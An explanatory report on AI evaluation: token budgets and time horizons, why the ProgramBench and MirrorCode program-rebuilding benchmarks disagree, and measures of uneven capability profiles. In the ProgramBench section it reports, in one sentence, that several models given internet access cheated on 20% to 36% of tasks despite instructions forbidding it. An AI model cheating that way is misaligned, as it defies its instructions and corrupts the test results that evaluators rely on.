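A time horizon is calculated from success rates, so it also rises with the budget. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task when it tracks horizons over time. Using the same cap for every model keeps them comparable, and without a cap they succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon.

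In July, AISI compared 80% horizons at budgets of 2.5 million and 50 million tokens. For current frontier models, the horizon rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, since the longest task in the suite takes 12 hours. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and AISI has few timed human attempts at them. In the May tests, Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt with only 2.5 million tokens, which is hard to reconcile with a frontier horizon of 2 hours at that budget. The 2-hour figure appears to come from a trend line fitted to several models, and a single model can lie far above such a line.

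Progress also looks faster at the larger budget. For models released over the past year, the growth rate in AISI's fitted trend is about 60% higher at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If horizons doubled every 4.7 months at the smaller budget, as AISI estimated in February, a 60% higher rate would double them about every 2.9 months. Newer models gain more from the extra tokens, so tests at the smaller budget underestimate them more.

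It is unclear how general this pattern is. In the seven-benchmark study, newer models gained more from each tenfold increase in tokens on FrontierMath, TerminalBench and the narrow cyber tasks, but showed little or no such trend on SWE-Bench Pro, Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* also finds no consistent trend in the gain per token, although newer models score higher and can use larger budgets.

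### How many tokens a long task needs

Longer tasks need more tokens. AISI took 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own cyber tasks and found the fewest tokens any model had used to solve each one. This minimum rose with the time the task takes a skilled human. Wasteful runs can't fully explain the pattern, since it held even for the successful runs that used the fewest tokens.

AISI describes the relationship as a power law, in which one quantity is proportional to another raised to a fixed exponent, here about 0.7 to 1.0. For example, it says a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week of work billions. It doesn't say which quantity is raised to the power, and its examples don't fit the most natural reading. The table applies three possible rules, each starting from 5,000 tokens for a one-minute task.

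| Rule | One minute | One hour | 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens grow as human time to the power 0.7 | 5,000 | 88,000 | 1.2 million |
| Tokens grow in proportion to human time | 5,000 | 300,000 | 12 million |
| Human time grows as tokens to the power 0.7 | 5,000 | 1.7 million | 340 million |
| AISI's examples | thousands | millions | billions |

The third rule comes closest to AISI's examples. If human time grows as tokens to the power 0.7, then tokens grow as human time to the power 1/0.7, or about 1.43. The examples are steeper, with an exponent of about 1.8 if they stand for one thousand, one million and one billion tokens. Most likely, the published exponent predicts human time from tokens and the examples are loosely rounded. This is an inference, since AISI described the underlying analysis as forthcoming.

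The reversed reading also roughly matches AISI's time horizons. Suppose an hour-long task needs one million tokens, and the tokens needed grow as human time to the power 1.43. A cap of 2.5 million tokens would then allow tasks of up to 1.9 hours, and a cap of 50 million would allow tasks of up to 15.5 hours, close to AISI's 2 and 14. With an exponent of 0.7, the same caps would allow tasks of up to 3.7 and 267 hours. The match is only suggestive, because the starting value of one million is a guess and a model may fail a long task for reasons other than its budget.

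Under any of these rules, a fixed cap cuts off the longest tasks first. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens, an agent can still make a full attempt at a ten-minute task, but may run out before it has done a tenth of a ten-hour task. The resulting failures look just like those of a model that can't handle long tasks. The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. With up to 100 million tokens, a later version of Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three of ten.

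The law describes an average, and single tasks can lie far from it. At one million tokens per hour and an exponent of 1.43, an eight-hour task should need about 20 million tokens, yet Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest narrow tasks with 2.5 million. Difficulty also rises unevenly with human time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks barely get harder for AI models between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, then get steadily harder. AISI notes that the minimum number of tokens may change as models improve, and has tested the law only on software and cyber tasks.

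### Spending and ability

If a score keeps rising with the budget, a developer can improve it by paying for more computation. METR quotes a 2025 warning by Kapoor and colleagues that there is seemingly no limit to how far scores can be raised this way. Their example is AlphaCode, an early programming model that solved almost nothing on its first try, over 15% of problems with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million. On this view, the score on a test with an unlimited budget depends more on how much the evaluator spends than on the model's ability.

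A model's computing budget alone doesn't determine its score. In *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), a benchmark on laying out the components of analogue chips, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.75 with 11.2 million tokens per task, while GLM-5.3 scored 0.48 with 34.5 million. McFadyen and colleagues likewise found that newer models improved mainly by solving more tasks and solving them more reliably, and less by using fewer tokens. Comparing two models at the same budget is still fair, but comparing them at several budgets is more informative. In a 2026 conference talk, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Brown also calls for curves of performance against compute instead of single scores.

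Evaluators can also compare the cost with what a human would charge. AISI's March study uses the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose a task takes an expert 20 hours, each attempt costs $80, and three in ten attempts succeed. Each success then costs about $267, compared with $2,000 for an expert at $100 an hour. On most tasks, a million retries would cost more than the human, even if one of them succeeded.

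If the power law's exponent is 1, tokens grow in proportion to human time, and the agent's cost relative to the human's is the same on long tasks as on short ones. With an exponent of 1.43, a task that takes a human ten times longer takes the agent 27 times as many tokens, so its relative cost rises by a factor of 2.7. That would matter little for an agent that starts out a hundred times cheaper, but the increases would add up over very long tasks.

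METR has proposed the expenditure horizon, a measure for tasks where both people and agents keep improving their results as they spend more. It is the budget at which people become better value than the agent. METR (2026) tried it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimates that each further 1% improvement in the speedrun costs about $2,500 in human labour. According to The Decoder, the best models had horizons in the low thousands of dollars, roughly the price of one such improvement, while people had put in about $250,000 of work in total. METR had not tested the newest models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.

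If a curve levels off, evaluators can report the plateau and the budget at which it begins. Spending more then doesn't change the score, so the objection no longer applies to that setup. If the score is still rising at the largest budget tested, they can report that budget and the rate of increase. Testing at large budgets need not be prohibitively expensive. AISI's runs of up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, although the total adds up over many tasks and repeats. AISI's later tool, described in *Optimal stopping*, saves money by continuing only the tests whose results are still uncertain.

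Some budgets are far larger than this. One model used up to a billion tokens on MirrorCode, a benchmark of rebuilding programs. At AISI's average price of about $10 for runs capped at 50 million tokens, a billion would cost at least $200, and an expensive model could cost many times that. But prices per token have been falling, and AISI warns that an ability too expensive for most users today may become affordable later. Similarly, METR cites research that found that any fixed level of performance quickly gets cheaper, while the best available performance stays expensive. Evaluators can reasonably stop at a modest budget if they want to know what a small business will do with a model this year, but they need to test at budgets that seem extravagant now to learn what a well-funded attacker could do, or what anyone could do in two years.

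## Two benchmarks on rebuilding programs and why they disagreed

In spring 2026, two groups of researchers tested whether AI models can rebuild existing programs without seeing the source code, and their results seem to contradict each other. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret et al., 2026) tested nine models on 200 programs. No model fully rebuilt any program, and the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on only 3% of the programs.

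The other benchmark, MirrorCode, comes from METR and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI. In April, *MirrorCode* (Rein, 2026) presented the benchmark's first results as evidence that AI can already do some coding tasks that take people weeks. Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt almost every program in the benchmark up to the size of gotree, a toolkit of about 16,000 lines for working with evolutionary trees. Yang and colleagues also tested Opus 4.6, so the disagreement must come from the tasks or the test conditions.

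### The two designs

In both benchmarks, the model gets a program it can run but not open, along with usage documentation, and has to write new code that behaves the same way. One program in ProgramBench is zstd, which compresses files. A test for it compresses random data, changes a single byte of the result and checks that the rebuilt program detects the corruption.

Neither benchmark allows internet access, because models can find the original code online. When Yang and colleagues allowed access as an experiment, a panel of nine AI judges flagged three of four models for cheating on 20% to 36% of tasks, although the instructions forbade it.

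| | ProgramBench | MirrorCode |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 200, with a median of 8,635 lines and a maximum of 2.7 million | 25, from small utilities to programs with tens of thousands of lines |
| Selection | Mostly automatic, with later audits | Vetted by hand for feasibility |
| What the model sees | Documentation and the executable | Documentation, the executable and about two-thirds of the tests |
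| Scaffold | mini-SWE-agent, with only a command line | Simple agent with a command line, a file editor, compaction and a tool that runs the visible tests |
| Limits per attempt | 1,000 steps and 6 hours, no cost limit | In the paper, 1 billion tokens except on the largest programs, no time limit; on the leaderboard, 10 billion tokens and 7 days |
| Source of hidden tests | About 80% written by an AI agent, the rest from the programs' own test suites | The programs' own test suites, real-world data and tests written with AI help |
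| Rule for a solved task | Every test passes | Every test passes |

An agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the ProgramBench tests. It read each program's source code, wrote tests, measured which lines they ran and wrote more tests for the lines they missed. The finished tests ran about 80% of a program's code on average. Using an automatic check to flag weak tests, such as those that only confirm that the program doesn't crash, lowered four leading models' pass rates by 20 to 30 percentage points. Tests written to reach every line probably cover more of a program's rarely used behaviour than tests based on real-world data, so ProgramBench's hidden tests may be harder than MirrorCode's.

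### The gotree run

In one run reported in Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, Claude Opus 4.7, which also came first in ProgramBench, rebuilt gotree, a toolkit with more than 40 commands, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes a human engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. At 40 hours a week and $100 an hour, that would cost $8,000 to $68,000, so even the lowest estimate is about 32 times what the model cost.

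Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both rebuilt gotree in several programming languages, for $100 to $400, according to the MirrorCode paper as quoted by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 466*. At least one run scored perfectly on 17 of the 25 programs, and the best run passed over 99% of the tests on four more. These counts take the best of many runs by several models. Opus 4.7 had the highest solve rate of any single model, at 56%, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

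The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that every model still failed the most complex tasks. The 19-day run cost $2,600. In the April results, Opus 4.6 failed to rebuild Pkl, an Apple configuration language with about 61,000 lines of code, within a budget of one billion tokens (about $550). One of MirrorCode's authors thought a larger budget might be enough. Line count is only a rough guide to difficulty. The benchmark also includes an 87,000-line program that just selects and reorders table columns, and presumably much of its code is unrelated to that task.

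The programs are open source, so the models had probably seen the original code in training. Epoch AI screened the programs for signs of memorisation. Models rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed on programs that did, which suggests that memorisation doesn't explain most of the successes. Epoch AI acknowledges that it may still have helped. A model that can't reproduce a program's code may still have learned how the program is organised, which would save it some of the design work.

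Yang and colleagues looked for a similar effect by making models write in a different programming language from the original program's. Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did noticeably worse, perhaps because they had been relying on remembered code or because they were worse at the other languages. All three GPT models did slightly better. Memorisation is unlikely to explain why the two benchmarks disagree, because the programs in ProgramBench are open source too.

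### One failed test in 2,001

The models never solved gotree under MirrorCode's own rule. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests and failed one on a rarely used command for editing dates. Epoch AI reasonably considers them near-perfect, but they would count as failures on either benchmark.

Requiring a rebuild to pass every test gets stricter as the number of tests grows. Programs in ProgramBench have a median of 770 tests. A rebuild with an independent 99.9% chance of passing each of 770 tests would pass them all only 46% of the time. In practice, one bug can break many tests, so failures tend to cluster and the actual chance would be higher.

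People also find the standard hard to meet. A software engineer who tried some of MirrorCode's tasks by hand couldn't remember ever getting a perfect score. An exact copy has to reproduce the original's bugs, which sometimes forced the engineer to spoil a clean design.

Visible tests make a perfect score easier to reach. If an agent can see two-thirds of the 770 tests and fixes every failure among them, only the roughly 260 hidden tests can still fail. The chance of a perfect score then rises from 46% to 77%, even if the agent learns nothing from the visible tests about the hidden ones.

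The rule still explains very little of the zero score on ProgramBench. If passing 95% of the tests had been enough, Opus 4.7 would have scored 3%. Its rebuilds passed only 51% of the tests on average, and 74% on the 28 easiest programs, so most of them were far from finished.

Program size doesn't explain the zero either. ProgramBench includes some enormous programs, such as FFmpeg, which converts audio and video, but more than half of its programs are smaller than gotree.

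### Whether the ProgramBench tasks were fair

In an online discussion, a MirrorCode author suspected that the ProgramBench team had under-elicited the models, set tasks that were unfair or impossible under the constraints, or done both.

The tasks could be unfair because the agent that wrote the tests had read the source code, while the model has only the documentation and whatever it discovers by running the program. One critic reported that the tests for seqtk, a toolkit for biological sequences, cover two commands that the model's documentation doesn't mention. Another found that the documentation supplied for FFmpeg contains little more than a note that the manual is online, where the model can't read it. When every test has to pass, one command that the model has no reasonable way of discovering makes the task practically impossible.

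Yang and colleagues anticipated this objection in their paper. They argue that every task is solvable by construction, because each test checks behaviour the model could have observed by running the same command. They also audited all 200 tasks and found no test that used an undocumented command or option, but the report about seqtk contradicts this finding.

MirrorCode's developers vetted programs by hand. The paper argues against doing the same because deciding which behaviour is meaningful and which is an accident of the implementation is too subjective and would not scale to a large benchmark. For example, whether the eighth decimal place of a result matters depends on what the program is for, and it matters a great deal when calculating a satellite's path.

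Even if every task is solvable by construction, a model may not be able to solve it in the time allowed. A program with 20 independent on-off options has about a million combinations of settings. An agent that tried ten combinations per second would need 29 hours to try them all, and ProgramBench allows six. A capable model can skip most combinations by reading the documentation and reasoning about what the program is for, but it may still miss some that the tests check.

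At least one task was possible, however. By 11 May, the *ProgramBench* leaderboard showed that GPT-5.5 had fully solved one program (0.5% of tasks) and passed at least 95% of the tests on 27 programs (13.5%). GPT-5.5 ran in the same scaffold at "xhigh" reasoning effort, while the models in the paper used their developers' default settings, so the improvement may come partly from the extra reasoning. In Snorkel AI's *Benchtalks 2*, John Yang, the lead author, compares the complaints to those about SWE-bench, which some people also considered impossible when it came out.

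Unfair tests could explain why models didn't get perfect scores on some programs, but they are less likely to explain why Opus 4.7's rebuilds failed about half of all tests, unless undocumented behaviour is far more common than the audit suggests.

### Whether the models stopped too soon

There is better evidence that the models were under-elicited. Yang and colleagues report that models submitted their work voluntarily in 98.1% of runs, and conclude that the limits didn't restrict their performance. That conclusion holds for most of the nine models, but Opus 4.6 ran out of time on 29 of the 200 programs. Opus 4.7 took 14 hours to complete the gotree run, so a six-hour limit would have ended it less than halfway through.

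More often, models submitted long before they reached any limit. Opus 4.7 spent an average of $3.81 per program, about one sixty-sixth of the cost of the gotree run. GPT-5.4 averaged 33 cents and 16 calls per program. It typically wrote nearly all of its code in a single step, and in 39.5% of its runs it never changed a file after creating it. Under METR's elicitation guidelines, many of these early submissions would count as spurious failures.

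Yang and colleagues doubt that longer runs would have helped much, because runs with more calls scored only slightly higher (a correlation of 0.27). But models probably work longer on harder programs and score lower on them, which would hide some of the benefit of extra work. The correlation also can't show how well Opus 4.7 would have done if it had been made to continue.

In MirrorCode, Epoch AI gives the agent a tool that runs the visible tests at any time without ending the attempt, so the agent can see how much is still wrong and has a reason to continue. An agent in ProgramBench could get similar feedback by running its own program and the original on the same inputs, but it would have to think of the inputs itself. If it overlooks an option, it won't test that option either, and its program may look finished when it isn't.

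The visible tests therefore probably explain more of the disagreement than the larger budget does, since a model that submits after 16 calls wouldn't have used a billion tokens even if allowed. This explanation also fits Ryan Greenblatt's view that models do much better when they can check their own work as they go. For Opus 4.6, the time limit probably mattered too.

The scaffold could matter in long runs, because mini-SWE-agent keeps the full history while MirrorCode's scaffold condenses it. It probably made little difference to the shortest runs, which would not have come close to filling the context window.

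### An experiment that would settle it

The most informative experiment would be to run Opus 4.7 on MirrorCode's programs under ProgramBench's conditions, with mini-SWE-agent, a six-hour limit and no visible tests. Models have already rebuilt most of these programs, so the tasks are possible. If Opus 4.7 solved almost none of them, the conditions would be enough to explain the disagreement. If it still solved about half, ProgramBench's programs or hidden tests would have to be harder.

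Evaluators could then add the visible tests, the longer time limit and MirrorCode's scaffold one at a time, scoring every version on the same hidden tests. If the visible tests alone restored most of the lost score, the lack of feedback would be the main cause of the loss. The reverse experiment would give Opus 4.7 the ProgramBench programs smaller than gotree, with a sample of their tests and MirrorCode's scaffold and budget. If a rebuild failed only a few hidden tests, a person could check whether the model had any reasonable way to discover the behaviour those tests cover.

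Both teams have released their code, including 22 of MirrorCode's 25 programs, so other researchers could run these experiments. One attempt at each of 20 programs would cost about $5,000 at the price of the gotree run.

It would be best to use the models from spring 2026, because newer ones may have been trained on this kind of task. Yang and colleagues note that the process they used to create ProgramBench can also produce training data, and *ProgramGym* (2026) describes training environments for agents that reproduce programs. If a newer model did well on ProgramBench without visible tests, that wouldn't show that the older models could have done so with better elicitation.

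## What a spiky capability profile is and how to measure it

Claude Opus 4.7 can rebuild a program as large as gotree almost perfectly. Yet the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that leading systems still struggled to reason about physical space and to recover from basic errors in longer work. It calls such performance "jagged".

Hans Moravec described uneven machine capabilities in 1988, noting that computers could be superhuman at some tasks and poor at others that seem basic, such as perception. In 2023, Dell'Acqua and colleagues described a "jagged technological frontier" after a field experiment with management consultants. As Gans (2026) summarises the experiment in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, AI substantially improved the consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar. The AI researcher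 Andrej Karpathy used the phrase "jagged intelligence" for the models themselves. By 2026, researchers were also writing about a "capabilities spike", meaning that AI agents are much stronger on some kinds of task than on others.

### Reference, scale and choice of tasks

A capability profile is a list of a model's scores on several kinds of task. The profile is spiky, or jagged, if the model's performance relative to a stated reference, usually human experts, is much stronger on some kinds of task than on others. Without a reference, the scores mostly reflect how hard each test is. A model that scores 60% in research mathematics and 90% in spelling may still be stronger at mathematics than at spelling relative to human experts.

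Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, turn this into a measurement. For each task i, they compare the model's score xᵢ with the human mean mᵢ and standard deviation sᵢ:

zᵢ = (xᵢ − mᵢ) / sᵢ.

They suggest capping z at a limit such as 3 in either direction, so that one extreme result can't dominate. Their jaggedness index is the standard deviation of the N capped scores around their average z̄:

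J = √( ((z₁ − z̄)² + … + (z_N − z̄)²) / N ).

J is zero if the model is equally far above or below people on every task. Morris and colleagues illustrate the index with two Google models and two tests, the AIME mathematics competition and the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1.

| Model | z, mathematics | z, visual reasoning | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 0.91 |

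The newer model looks smoother, mainly because it is better at the puzzles. But the example uses two different reference groups, since Morris and colleagues treat the mathematics group as experts and the puzzle group as people in general. Compared with ordinary adults, both models would probably reach the cap of 3 in mathematics, and J would be 2.01 and 1.26.

The tests also have ceilings. A perfect AIME score of 15 gives a z of 2.50, and a perfect ARC-AGI-1 score gives 1.57, so a model with both would still have a J of 0.47. Gemini 2.5 Pro was already close to the AIME ceiling, which may explain some of the later smoothing.

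J depends heavily on the choice of tasks. For example, a pocket calculator beats almost everyone at addition, multiplication, division and square roots, so it scores 3 on each and J is zero. If we replace three of these tasks with translation, essay writing and map reading, and the calculator scores −3 on each new task, J rises to 2.6.

People also have uneven abilities. A tax lawyer may know far more tax law than the average adult but no more chemistry, and is far behind the best specialist in nearly every field. Everyone has a spiky profile when compared with the best specialists, so calling a model spikier than people requires comparing it with individuals. If people's scores in mathematics and visual reasoning are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5, about one person in 370 would have a gap between the two z-scores as large as Gemini 2.5 Pro's, and about one in 15 would have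 a gap as large as Gemini 3 Pro's.

How uneven a profile looks depends just as much on whether it is measured in time horizons or success rates. In his post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt estimated that time horizons are about 20 times longer on easily checked software tasks than on METR's suite. Suppose a model's horizons are 200 hours on the easily checked tasks and 10 hours on METR's suite, and its success rate falls with task length along METR's curve with β = 1. On one-hour tasks, it would succeed 99.5% of the time on the first kind and 90.9% on the second, which looks fairly even. On 100-hour tasks, the rates would be 66.7% and 9.1%, even though the ratio between the horizons is the same.

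Neither raw scores nor z-scores are a natural scale for capability. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI has no measure like degrees Celsius, where one more unit always means the same amount. Getting six answers right instead of four doesn't make someone 50% better at mathematics. A z-score has a clear meaning, but it only shows how unusual a result would be among people. Claims about the size of a spike therefore hold only for the scale used. The ranking of models on a task depends less on the scale, because it stays the same under any rescaling that keeps higher scores above lower ones.

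Evaluators also have to decide which tasks belong in the profile. Morris and colleagues note that a list of cognitive abilities, such as memory and reasoning, needs only ten or twenty entries but may not predict how well a model does workplace tasks. Lists of practical skills are easier for users to interpret but can be very long; the European classification ESCO has about 14,000. Evaluators could instead use the tasks that people already give to AI, but those tasks change as the technology does.

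*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) notes that benchmark developers often select tasks that current models do poorly compared with people. Humanity's Last Exam, for example, excluded questions that the best models of the time could answer. A profile built from such benchmarks makes models look weaker relative to people than one built from randomly chosen tasks.

### Uneven models and models that differ

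The claim that a single model is much better at some things than at others is easy to confuse with the claim that models differ in what they are good at, with one leading in law and another in mathematics. The invented scores below, in percent correct, show that a group of models can fit the first claim without fitting the second.

| | Programming | Mathematics | Reading diagrams | Planning a project |
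|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 35 | 10 | 5 |
| Model B | 60 | 55 | 15 | 8 |
| Model C | 90 | 85 | 25 | 12 |
| Human experts | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

C beats B and B beats A on every task, so a single number is enough to rank the models. But each model does about eight times as well on its best task as on its worst. The ranking can't include the experts, because C beats them at programming and mathematics but falls far behind them on the other two tasks.

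The spikes almost disappear if each model is compared with the average of the three models instead of with the experts. C is then 42% to 50% above average on every task, and A is 37% to 40% below. All three models are weak at reading diagrams and planning, so comparing them with one another hides the weakness.

Conversely, if several models score between 69% and 71% on every task, their ranking may change from task to task even though each profile is nearly flat.

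### One general factor or separate dimensions

Statistical studies of benchmark scores compare models with each other, so they are evidence about whether models differ in their strengths. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rests on the finding that models mostly share the same strengths. It combines scores on 39 benchmarks into one number per model, using a method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that, like item response theory, puts ability and difficulty on one scale. For each benchmark, Epoch AI then draws an S-shaped curve that predicts a model's score from its ECI. The predictions match the real scores well, which wouldn't happen if models had unrelated strengths.

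Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines the variation between models that remains after accounting for this general factor. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models, then the sum that accounts for the most of the remaining variation, and so on. The largest component accounts for about half the variance. Its weights are all positive, so a model that scores high on it tends to do well on all the benchmarks.

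The next component is only borderline significant. It gives positive weight to agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, and negative weight to vision and very advanced mathematics. The five models that score highest on it are all versions of Claude and the five lowest are all from OpenAI, which is why the title refers to "Claudiness". Anthropic seems to have specialised its models for agentic work, but this component explains much less of the variation than the general factor does.

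The general factor may look stronger in these data than it is among models of the same age. Epoch AI warns that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations between benchmarks. Suppose two abilities are unrelated among models of the same year, but both improve over time, and this improvement spreads the scores three times as widely as the differences within a year do. Across all years, the two abilities would have a correlation of

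3² / (3² + 1²) = 0.9.

Few models have been tested on every benchmark, so Epoch AI filled in the missing scores using the five nearest neighbours in the data. This could make models look more alike than they are.

The best evidence for separate dimensions comes from Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReLE*, who tested 304 models in Chinese on 22 dimensions, including medicine, law, reasoning and tool use. They measure what they call anisotropy, or unevenness, with the index

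I = 1 − (average of ρᵢⱼ over all pairs of dimensions),

where ρᵢⱼ is the correlation, across models, between scores on dimensions i and j. With 22 dimensions there are 231 pairs. If every pair of dimensions were perfectly correlated, the index would be 0, and if they were unrelated on average, it would be 1. Fang and colleagues found 0.74, so the average correlation was only 0.26. Professional fields had correlations of 0.54 to 0.61 with one another but only 0.26 with general reasoning and language.

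For the three invented models, the index would be about 0.002, although all their profiles are very uneven. A value of 0.74 is therefore evidence that models differ in their strengths, but it doesn't show how uneven any one model is. To measure unevenness within a model, Fang and colleagues separately divide the standard deviation of its scores by the mean score plus 0.1. Applied directly to the invented scores, this gives 0.47 for A, 0.52 for B and 0.55 for C. But they first adjust each dimension for how well ten leading models do on it, which can hide weaknesses that all the leading models share.

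*Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* (Shu and Wei, 2026) proposes measuring the variance of a model's gains across abilities during training. This would show which abilities a training run improved most, but a model can gain equally in every ability and still end up with an uneven profile.

The results from Epoch AI and *ReLE* are more alike than "one factor" and "separate dimensions" suggest. *ReLE*'s 22 standardised dimensions have an average correlation of 0.26, so the largest component must account for at least 29% of the variance, and there is still a general factor. In Epoch AI's data, about half the variation lies outside the largest component. If that component accounts for half the variance, the average correlation is at most about 0.5.

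Fang and colleagues also recalculated the overall ranking with different weights, favouring general abilities, professional fields or reasoning. The average model moved by up to 11.4 places, compared with about five on two older Chinese benchmarks. They take this as proof that models are highly specialised, but most models that do well under one set of weights also do well under the others. A move of 11.4 places is less than 4% of the list of 304, and a model's positions in two unrelated rankings of that length would differ by about 101 places on average. The changes could still matter to a company choosing between the best models, since Gemini 3 Pro fell from first to twelfth place.

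Some of the differences may come from elicitation. Specialised agent models scored 74.8 on tool use, while commercial models scored 62.4. Fang and colleagues attribute this gap mainly to the agent models having trained on the tool-calling format the test required. The commercial models often lost marks for wordy answers or for not calling a tool in that format. A better prompt or scaffold might close much of the gap.

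The evidence fits a substantial general factor and some specialisation, but it doesn't show what causes the general factor. Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, and scores rise together only because developers work on all of them at once. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI considers Claudiness weak evidence for the contingent world and thinks developers' heavy spending on specialised training data may be stronger evidence.

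An unusual benchmark that no developer had trained for could help decide between them. If scores on it still followed the general factor, that would favour the deep explanation. Such a benchmark is hard to find because outsiders don't know what was in the models' training data.

### Cognitive profiles of six systems

*Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, August 2026) profiles six AI systems on 18 capabilities related to memory, control of attention and behaviour, understanding of objects and space, and communication with others.

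Prunty and colleagues took existing benchmarks and had a language model rate how much of each capability every question demands, from 0 (none) to 5 (a very high level). The ratings follow written rubrics in which most adults could meet a demand of 1 and only a small minority could meet a demand of 5. They then estimate a system's capability from the level of demand at which its performance drops sharply. If a system solved 95% of the questions with a working-memory demand of 2, 80% of those with a demand of 3 and 10% of those with a demand of 4, its working memory would be between 3 and 4.

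An ordinary benchmark score gives the share of tasks a model passed but not how difficult they were. Prunty and colleagues compare it to knowing that a high jumper cleared the bar on 85% of attempts without knowing how high the bar was. If we know that the jumper can clear two metres, we can predict the result at a new height.

The systems' performance varied more across cognitive dimensions than across model families. This resembles the invented table, where the models have the same strengths and weaknesses. It also fits a general factor, since models with similar profiles would mostly rank in the same order on every task.

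The levels include a human reference, but Prunty and colleagues set them by intuition about how common each ability is, without testing people. If a system reaches level 4 in memory and level 2 in understanding space, how uneven the system is depends on that intuition. Using a language model as the rater could also introduce errors. Prunty and colleagues reply that the model only applies rubrics that people wrote, and that such models agree well with human experts on this task.

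In a survey, 410 employees in six occupational domains rated how important each capability is for their work. Combining their ratings with the profiles gives scores that can help a company decide where to try AI first. The scores can't show that a system is good enough for a job, because the employees rated how important each capability is, not how much of it the job requires.

### Why users can't easily find the weak spots

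A company could work around an AI model's weak spots if it knew where they were. Gans built an economic model of what happens when users don't know.

Tasks lie along a line, and each has a correct numerical answer. The answers follow a Brownian motion, a random path in which the difference between two answers has a variance equal to the distance between their tasks. Nearby tasks therefore tend to have similar answers, but the path is rough. The AI knows the right answer at certain points, scattered at random with an average of λ per unit of length. Between two known points a and b, it draws a straight line, and its expected squared error at task x is

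error(x) = (x − a)(b − x) / (b − a).

The error is zero at the known points and largest halfway between neighboring ones. Its average over a gap of length X is X/6. The user gets a value of 1 − error/q from using the AI and zero from not using it, where q is high when mistakes matter little or are easy to check. The user knows how good the AI is on average but not where the known points are.

Gans's main result follows from the fact that a random task is more likely to fall in a long gap than in a short one. He compares the AI to a bridge whose spans are alternately two and eight metres long. The average span is five metres, but someone crossing the bridge spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average span they experience is

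0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres.

With randomly scattered points, the average gap is 1/λ, but the average gap around a user's task is 2/λ. Users therefore run into the weak spots more often than expected from counting the gaps.

Suppose q is 1, so that using the AI without seeing the spans is worthwhile only if the experienced average is below six metres. The user should then not use it, because they would lose about 0.13 per task on average. A user who could see the spans would use the AI only for the short ones and gain about 0.13 per task, counting the avoided tasks as zero. Knowing where the AI is reliable therefore makes it worth using, even if the AI doesn't improve.

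Doubling the number of known points shortens the spans to one and four metres. The experienced average falls to 3.4 metres, so even blind use is now worthwhile, but the user still spends 80% of the distance on the longer spans. In this model, scaling up an AI reduces its errors but leaves it just as uneven in relative terms. This assumes that new knowledge is spread in the same way as the old. A developer who trained the AI on its weak areas would shorten the long spans first.

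The difference between five and 6.8 metres also depends on the benchmark counting every gap equally. If evaluators drew test questions at random from users' actual tasks, long gaps would appear in the test as often as they do in use, and the difference would disappear. A benchmark that developers filtered for hard questions could even make the AI look worse than users find it. The model therefore supports testing on realistic tasks more than it supports assuming that benchmarks always overstate AI's abilities.

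Gans's assumptions also help explain why people are slow to learn from experience what an AI can do. A success is little evidence about distant tasks, and on a rough path even a nearby task can have a quite different answer. Real tasks also vary in many properties at once, such as subject, length and format. Testing ten values of one property takes ten trials, but testing every combination of ten values for three properties takes a thousand. Someone who stops using the AI for a kind of task after one bad failure also won't find out whether that failure was an exception or whether a later version does better.

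Human intuition is a poor substitute for such testing. An employer can assume that nearly every adult who drafts good contracts can also read a simple floor plan, but an AI model that drafts good contracts may not be able to. The model's wrong answers may also sound as confident as its right ones. Morris and colleagues warn that users who see impressive results in one area may overestimate how well the model does on its weakest tasks and trust it too much elsewhere.

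### Weak domains and sensitivity to wording

Gans also counts it as jaggedness when a small change in phrasing or formatting turns a right answer into a wrong one. This differs from weakness in a whole domain, and Fang and colleagues likewise distinguish sensitivity to prompts from the broad structure of a model's abilities.

Suppose two models answer ten questions about law and ten about physical space, with each question asked in several wordings. One model gets the same nine law questions and the same five spatial questions right in every wording. The other gets seven right in each subject, but a different seven whenever the wording changes. Only the first model has an uneven profile, although the second model's answers are less stable.

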